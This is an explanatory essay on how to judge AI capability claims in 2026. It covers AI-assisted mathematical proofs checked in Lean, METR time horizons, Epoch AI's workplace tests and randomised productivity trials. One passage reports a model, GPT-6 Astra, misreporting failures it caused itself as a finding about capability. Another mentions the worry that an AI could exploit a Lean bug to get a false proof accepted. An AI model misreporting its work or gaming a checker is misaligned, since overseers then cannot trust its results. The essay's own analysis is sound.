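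But when Leech and colleagues wrote, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Lean only checks that a proof is valid for the formal statement it is given. Suppose a conjecture says that infinitely many numbers have some rare property, and the formal version accidentally defines the property so that every even number has it. Lean would accept a short proof of that version, but the conjecture would still be open.

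OpenAI says almost all the results came from one agent and one prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the results, so outsiders can't check whether the other prompts contained hints.

In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer recognises some of the model's ideas, including a favourite trick that replaces one kind of geometric object with another from a different field. The model used this trick and two papers that relied on it to solve two problems that Sauer says "could not be farther apart". He calls the solutions deeply creative. The model didn't invent the trick but found where else it would work, which is also how Sauer describes much of what mathematicians do.

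### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is about how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Near *x*, about one number in ln *x* is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. Adding up these chances for all numbers up to a million gives about 78,627, and the actual number of primes is 78,498. The hypothesis says that, for numbers up to *n*, this kind of estimate is never wrong by much more than √*n*, which is 1,000 here. Counting primes can't prove the hypothesis, because there are infinitely many values of *n* to check.

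One of OpenAI's October results proved a weaker version, in which the error is at most about *n*^(7/8). For *n* = 10^24, that allows an error of roughly 10^21, while the full hypothesis allows only about 10^12. This result didn't come from OpenAI's standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues assume it took far more computing than the others.

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof of the full hypothesis in 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct. They used four checks that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published nine days earlier, according to KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026).

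| What could have gone wrong | How the communities ruled it out |
|---|---|
| The formal statement isn't the Riemann hypothesis | The statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, where experts had checked it |
| The code doesn't run for other people | Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof |
| The code proves something that only looks like that statement | Two independent tools compared the theorem with the statement in Mathlib |
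| Lean has a bug that lets a false proof through | Several other checkers, written in different programming languages, also accepted the proof |

The last check matters because past bugs in Lean have allowed proofs that 0 = 1. Aaronson thinks a sufficiently motivated AI could exploit such a bug. Two of the additional checkers have been proved unable to accept a false proof, assuming that standard set theory is sound. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that all 175,187 parts of the code compiled without errors. He ran his checks with Claude Code, another Anthropic product, but separate programs did the checking, and other people could run them too.

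Selection is less of a worry here than with a long list of problems. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky points out that, before a model solved this problem, people had named it more often than any other as a warning sign of very capable AI (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). A week before the announcement, forecasters still expected a proof around 2035.

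The human contribution was much larger than in the unit distance case. In a letter that Mowshowitz quotes, Alpöge says he had been trying to combine two ideas in a simplified setting, and that he guided the work to the right counterpart of that setting. An older argument by Stepanov had settled a similar question about a different kind of number system, but one of its main tools has no obvious equivalent for whole numbers. Claude suggested replacing that tool with a very long chain of constructions, and Alpöge cites the chain's length as an example of a step that would astonish other mathematicians. He writes that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". His timeline begins with an OpenAI result on 6 October and ends 41 days later, so another company's model also contributed to the starting point.

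This is strong evidence that an expert in number theory and Claude could prove the Riemann hypothesis together, but it doesn't show that Claude could have done it alone. Alpöge works for the company that makes Claude, and his letter is the main evidence of who did what. Researchers could test how much his guidance mattered by giving Claude the same starting material without his guidance, or by having other number theorists guide the model.

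### Are models only good at counterexamples?

Gowers was relieved in May because he thought a counterexample might take less insight than a proof. If models solved open problems mainly by finding counterexamples, their successes would be weaker evidence of their ability in the rest of mathematics.

The later results don't support this. The Riemann hypothesis needed a proof. Leech and colleagues counted 78 counterexamples among the 372 problems (21 percent) in OpenAI's October release.

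*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most-discussed problems, 32 were resolved in the six months to early December 2026, during the wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025 combined, and the previous record for a single year was four. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the results people obtained over the past decade.

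The ranking has an advantage over a company's list of successes because it also includes the 68 problems that are still open. But it measures attention rather than difficulty. Some problems get many mentions because other results depend on them, and a neglected problem may be just as hard. The count also doesn't show how much people contributed to each solution.

### Does anyone have to understand the proof?

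In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede argue that a proof has to do more than pass a computer check. They say people must be able to understand and share it, and it must give them insight. A traditional proof lets a mathematician see for herself why a theorem is true, without taking anyone's word for it. Nobody can do that with 17 million lines of code. At five seconds a line, reading them once would take about 12 years of full-time work.

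The length is already less of a problem. Five days after the release, a 76,000-line version appeared, and the mathematician Michael Rubinstein confirmed it with his own computer checks. Someone reading at the same speed could finish it in under three weeks. But they could read every line without understanding why the theorem is true, and KIberblick wrote on 22 November that nobody had yet understood the proof.

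De Toffoli and Duede's objection is mainly about the value of the result. If they are right about the word "proof", Alpöge and Claude produced a certificate that the hypothesis is true, rather than a proof of it. But Alpöge and Claude still found a valid chain of steps that people had failed to find since 1859, so the objection shouldn't lower our estimate of what the system can do. Explaining a proof is a separate capability, which we could test by asking experts to reconstruct the argument from the model's explanation.

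Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, compares formal proofs with computer programs. People accept that a neural network plays chess well if it can beat a grandmaster, even though nobody can read the reasons for its moves in its weights. The comparison works for capability but less well for value, because a chess program only has to win, while mathematicians also want ideas they can use elsewhere.

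Some results have already provided such ideas. A week after the unit distance disproof, people adapted its technique to disprove another major conjecture, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings*. Bloom thinks the disproof taught mathematicians something about geometry, but probably less than a proof would have. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) says he knows of no direct practical use for any of the 372 October results, but he expects some to follow if people come to understand the ideas. He also quotes the Association for Human Mathematics, which complained that mathematicians "did not ask for this work to be done". That complaint is about how companies should treat a profession, and it makes sense only if the models can do the work.

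Human guidance affects what we can conclude about a model's capability. Gary Marcus pointed out that a mathematician had to guide Claude's work on the Riemann hypothesis. That is a good reason to credit the result to both of them, but not to dismiss Claude's part, since number theorists had worked on the problem for generations without it.

### What the parrot label now has to fit

Aaronson's title about stochastic parrots that had apparently proved the Riemann hypothesis is funny because parrots repeat what they hear, and nobody had written this proof before. People can still use the label to say that a model has no access to meaning. A Lean proof consists of symbols that follow formal rules, so a system could in principle write one without connecting any word to the world. The philosophical arguments about meaning are therefore as strong or weak as they were before November.

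Anyone who keeps the label has to accept that combining linguistic forms by probability can help produce a long, valid proof of something that no training text had established. They can no longer use the label to predict that models will only repeat what they have read or will fail at hard mathematics. As with arithmetic, they can reply that other work needs more than form, but only if they name that work in advance.

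Enthusiasts also have to say how far the results extend. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* calls the first major successes an "existence proof" that AI can make highly significant contributions to research mathematics. Yudkowsky expects the same methods to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". OpenAI suggests that a model that can keep a long argument coherent will also be useful in biology, engineering and medicine.

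These are reasonable predictions, but a proof doesn't test them. No program can check a contract the way Lean checks a proof. A reviewer may have to guess what the parties intended, and an error may go unnoticed for years. The same models can be uneven at ordinary work like this, so we have to measure their performance on it separately.

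## Weigh performance in real work

Ordinary work differs from mathematics in other ways besides how hard it is to check. Someone writing a report on a new data centre must first decide what readers need to know. The report may take days, and a poor decision about what matters can spoil it even if every later step is correct.

Developers have good reason to expect models to be weaker here. Reinforcement learning works well in mathematics and coding, where a program can check each attempt. It is harder to use when people disagree about what counts as success or learn only months later whether an attempt succeeded.

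In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 solved some software tasks that none of the public models METR had tried could solve. But on an open-ended research task, it made poor choices about how to measure success and which information to prioritise.

Inflated labels tend to obscure the difference between a demonstration and real work. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) defines artificial general intelligence as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks people do on a computer. Mollick thinks Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 almost qualifies, but calls it "jagged" because it still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks. In one demonstration, he asked Fable for the most impressive thing he could share with his readers, and it made a video without further help. The video shows real skill,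 but the model could choose what to make, which an employee usually can't do.

### One organisation's own work

Epoch AI, which runs FrontierMath, has also tested models on the work of its own staff. It started small, as Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) describes. In February the researcher Anson Ho gave AI agents three of his regular tasks:

- Claude Code rebuilt an interactive web page for an economic model with more than forty parameters. The page worked, but many of its predictions were wrong.
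- Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an article from data that Ho supplied. After about forty comments from him, it still had so many small errors that he would rather have started again.
- ChatGPT Atlas, an agent that operates a web browser, copied an article into a publishing site but made up the footnotes.

How hard a task is for people is a poor guide to how hard it is for models. Ho finds writing an article easier than building the web page, but he expected AI to take about a year longer to master the writing.

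By October, Epoch AI had expanded this into a larger test. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, data centre research and research design. Each of six models got a workspace, a Google account and roughly the information a new employee would get. Each model had one attempt at each task, with no human help.

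*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) scores a model's work on a task by the share of items it meets on the checklist Epoch AI would use for an employee. According to the paper, a score of 100 percent would mean that Epoch AI could safely automate the task. The best models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 percent.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports the November results for newer models. Graders again marked the work by hand, and none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent of the standard and Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent. The two models score roughly the same on Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores, so an employer who relied on the index would have missed this difference.

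A model can meet most of a task's requirements and still never produce acceptable work, just as a model that gets most digits right may rarely get a whole ten-digit number right. Some requirements are also harder than others. Hong and colleagues found that models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that somebody could run.

In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit too low for the models it was testing, and 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. Astra then reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do, although the output limit had caused them. Some readers of Apple's puzzle study made the same mistake.

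Hong's November study found that the models repeatedly reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, so a model reviewing its own report may miss the flaws.

Epoch AI's standard for its own staff is demanding, and some buyers don't need work that good. Two Claude models fell short of that standard but did as well as a contractor at analysing a data centre. A company that normally pays a contractor for this could reasonably consider using one of them.

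The finding that no model met the standard "on any task" also depends on how Epoch AI chose the tasks. Before the October results, it removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. If an organisation keeps removing tasks that models can do, models will always look unready on the tasks that remain. The tasks also come from a single small research organisation, so the scores may not apply to a hospital or a law firm.

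### How long a task can a model do?

METR's time horizon puts models on a scale that people find easier to understand than a percentage. A model's 50 percent time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. It doesn't measure how long the model works, which is usually much less than a person's time when the model succeeds.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the calculation. METR first pays people to do the tasks, most of which involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours. Each model then attempts every task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

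ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *α* − *β* log₂ *t*

Here *p* is the chance of success and *t* is the time a person needs. A higher *α* means a more capable model, and *β* determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At the 50 percent horizon the left side is zero, so log₂ *t* = *α*/*β*.

OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, had a 50 percent horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Its 80 percent horizon was only 25 minutes, according to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*. These two points determine the whole curve. The left side rises from 0 to ln 4, or 1.39, as the task gets shorter by a factor of 5.5, which is about 2.45 halvings. *β* is therefore about 0.56, and the curve gives these predictions:

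| Time a skilled person needs | Predicted success rate for GPT-5 |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 94% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 66% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |

Someone who heard only that GPT-5 could "do two-hour tasks" might give it one-hour tasks and be surprised when it failed a third of them. Extending the curve to a 99 percent success rate gives a horizon of about half a minute, but METR doesn't publish such figures because it has too few tasks to measure them. A few broken tasks could also make a 99 percent success rate impossible for any model.

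The 50 percent is an average across tasks, not the chance of success on each one. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. A user who repeats the same kind of task could therefore do much better or much worse than 50 percent.

### What the 2026 figures show

Horizons grew quickly in early 2026. METR estimated about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. In January, Cotra had predicted that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By March she thought her software engineering forecasts were much too conservative (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

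The individual estimates are very uncertain. The 95 percent interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, partly because METR had few long tasks. In its February 2026 progress report, METR said that most tasks in the original calculation took people eight hours or less. When it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that it couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

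The long-run trend is more reliable than any one figure. One of the original researchers puts the doubling time at six to seven months in a list of limitations that METR published in January 2026. If every estimate were double the true value, this rate would be the same, and models would reach a given horizon only six to seven months later.

In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), an update with much longer tasks and some that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that exponential improvement continued on tasks that a program can check. But when models had to design new tests for AI, METR's staff found none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

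Language models are improving at judgement too. METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, while models from a year earlier were "clearly below" it. Evidently a design could pass METR's bar even if its staff didn't want to use it. In the same month, METR called Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on checkable tasks, but thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development. Anthropic had the chance to edit METR's summary before publication.

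### Objections to the time horizon

The formula assumes that every doubling of a task's length makes it harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AIs. They found that a task's difficulty for AI hardly changes as the time a human needs for it rises from 2 to 30 minutes. Raising an AI's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

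GPT-5's 80 percent horizon of 25 minutes falls in the flat region, where a small change in the success rate can change the horizon a lot. METR also calculates that figure from one curve fitted to all the tasks, rather than measuring it separately. A model that improves only on very long tasks therefore gets a flatter curve, which can lower its 80 percent horizon. Nguyen and Fithian propose a more flexible curve that predicts success better, but they don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

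*How to game the METR plot* objects to the choice of tasks. Only 14 tasks fell in the range of lengths that mattered for the models it discusses, and most were cybersecurity competitions or machine-learning problems. Developers train models on these kinds of tasks, and solving one or two more would noticeably lengthen a model's horizon. So a longer horizon might be weak evidence of how well a model does other work.

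METR has found large differences between fields. Horizons in mathematics are similar to those in software, but horizons for tasks that involve reading a screen and using a mouse are 40 to 100 times shorter. At that ratio, a five-hour horizon would shrink to between 3 and 8 minutes. METR also found that models do worse on "messier" tasks, and that scores are substantially lower when people judge the whole result than when it is checked automatically. OpenAI has reported a similar gap between METR's original tasks and real ones set by its employees, according to Newsroom America.

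METR times skilled people who don't know the project, much like a new employee or a freelance contractor. Somebody who has worked on the same code for years might do a "two-hour" task in much less time, so a model with a two-hour horizon can't necessarily do what that person does in two hours.

Even if a model's horizon is correct, a manager deciding whether to use the model also has to consider how long its work takes to check. Suppose a lawyer takes *T* minutes to review a contract alone and *c* minutes to check a model's review, and has to redo the work whenever the model fails. If the model succeeds with probability *p*, the average time is *c* + (1 − *p*)*T*. With *T* = 60 and *p* = 0.5, a 15-minute check brings the average to 45 minutes, a quarter less than working alone. If checking takes 40 minutes, the average is 70, and the lawyer would be faster without the model. These averages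 assume that the lawyer notices every failure.

### Trials with and without AI

A randomised trial measures the time people save after subtracting the time they spend writing prompts and checking results. In an ordinary comparison, people may use AI for their easiest tasks and then credit it for how quickly they finished. Randomly assigning tasks to be done with or without AI prevents this, because easy and hard tasks are equally likely to end up in either group.

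The best-known trial is METR's *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, by Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025). Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks from large software projects that they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly assigned each task to either allow or forbid the use of AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

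| | Effect of AI on the time a task took |
|---|---|
| Developers' prediction beforehand | 24% less |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured | 19% more |

A task that took 100 minutes without AI would have taken about 119 minutes with it, and the developer would have believed it took about 80. The 95 percent interval for the slowdown runs from about 2 to 39 percent, so the slowdown may have been small, but the interval doesn't include any time saving.

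This result comes from tools that are now out of date and from people who knew their projects extremely well, and so had less to gain from help. It is still a good reason to distrust people's impressions of how much time AI saves them, whether they are enthusiasts or sceptics.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 and reported on it in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (February 2026). Developers from the first trial now took about 18 percent less time with AI, with an interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. New recruits took 4 percent less time, with an interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more, so both intervals include no effect.

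METR thought the true savings were probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30 to 50 percent of those who took part said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. Suppose a developer's tasks all take equally long without AI, and AI halves the time for half of them and makes no difference to the rest. AI then saves 25 percent of the total time, but if the developer holds back all the tasks it helps with, the trial will find no saving.

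A newer design avoids this by giving everyone the same task. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours of active working time to make a model-training program run faster. They were randomly assigned to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. The Fable group needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the Opus group reached in eight, a speed-up of about 1.8 times.

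Both groups used AI, so the 1.8 compares two models and doesn't measure how much either one helps compared with working without AI. It also comes from a single task whose result is easy to measure. Newsroom America mentions another METR study from November, which suggested that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. Although the two numbers are similar, they measure different things, so neither is evidence for the other.

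### Better than which experts?

As with GPT-4's bar exam percentile, a claim that a model beats "experts" depends on who the experts are and what they had to do. *TasteVal*, by Jaffe and Sherburn (October 2026), tests how well models and people choose experiments. Participants designed experiments for eight open-ended AI research tasks and drew conclusions from the results, while the same coding agent ran everyone's experiments. The study recruited 24 experts, and Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental computing 2.3 times as efficiently as the best expert attempt on each task.

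Beating the best of several expert attempts is stronger evidence than beating a typical expert, because the best attempt is usually well above average. If experts' results follow a bell curve, the best of three is on average about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 24 is about 1.95 above it. The evidence is stronger when more people tried each task, and when the recruits were among the best in their field.

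The fixed coding agent makes the comparison more informative, because a model can't win just by writing code faster than people. It also narrows the claim, because researchers normally run many of their own experiments and may notice something odd in the process. The 2.3 figure means that Opus's experiments would need about 43 percent as much computing as the best expert attempt to reach the same result. It doesn't include the cost of running Opus or the experts' pay.

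TasteVal and Epoch AI's study seem to reach different conclusions about whether models can plan research. This may be partly because TasteVal must score progress to calculate efficiency, while Epoch AI's staff judged whether a plan was good enough to use. A model could be excellent at finding the next useful experiment for a given goal but poor at deciding which findings matter to readers. The two studies also tested different models and tasks, so we can't tell from them which explanation is right. Jaffe and Sherburn found that models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025, so any comparison with experts may soon be out of date.

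GDPval, a test by Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI, compares models with professionals from 44 occupations who have an average of 14 years of experience. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had matched those professionals by February 2026, according to Epoch AI, yet the agents Ho tried that month failed at his three ordinary tasks. GDPval gives a model a defined assignment and compares finished products, whereas Ho asked whether he would use the result in his own work.

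| Test | Comparison | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Skilled people who are new to the project | Length of tasks the model can do |
| GDPval | Professionals with long experience | Quality of the finished product |
| Epoch AI's study | The standard for its employees | Share of requirements met |
| METR's 2025 trial | The same developers without AI | Time per task |
| METR's November pilot | People using an older model | Human hours needed for the same result |
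| TasteVal | The best expert attempt on each task | Computing used by experiments |

### Choosing a test for a decision

A forecaster estimating how capable models may be in two years needs measurements made the same way over a long period, so the time horizon is useful despite its wide error bars. A research laboratory that wants help choosing experiments would learn more from TasteVal. Neither is much use to a law firm deciding whether to buy a model for reviewing contracts.

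If the firm wants the model to work alone, it should follow Epoch AI and test the model on the firm's own past work. Before looking at any output, the lawyers should write down what they would accept from a colleague. They should then grade the model's reviews mixed with reviews by people, without knowing which are which. The firm also needs to test enough contracts, because even if the model makes no serious mistake in 60, its true rate of serious mistakes could plausibly be as high as about 5 percent, which may be too high when a missed clause could cost millions.

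If lawyers will check every review, a randomised trial is better. The firm can assign contracts at random to lawyers with and without the model, and include every contract that arrives so that lawyers can't hold back the ones they would rather do with AI. If the lawyers already refuse to work without AI, the firm can compare two models instead, but then it won't learn how much either one saves.

The trial should record the total time for each contract, because the lawyers may be wrong about how much time they save. It should also measure quality, since a lawyer who trusts the model too much might finish sooner and miss more errors. The firm can plant errors in some contracts and count how many each group finds, as long as somebody removes the errors before a client signs.
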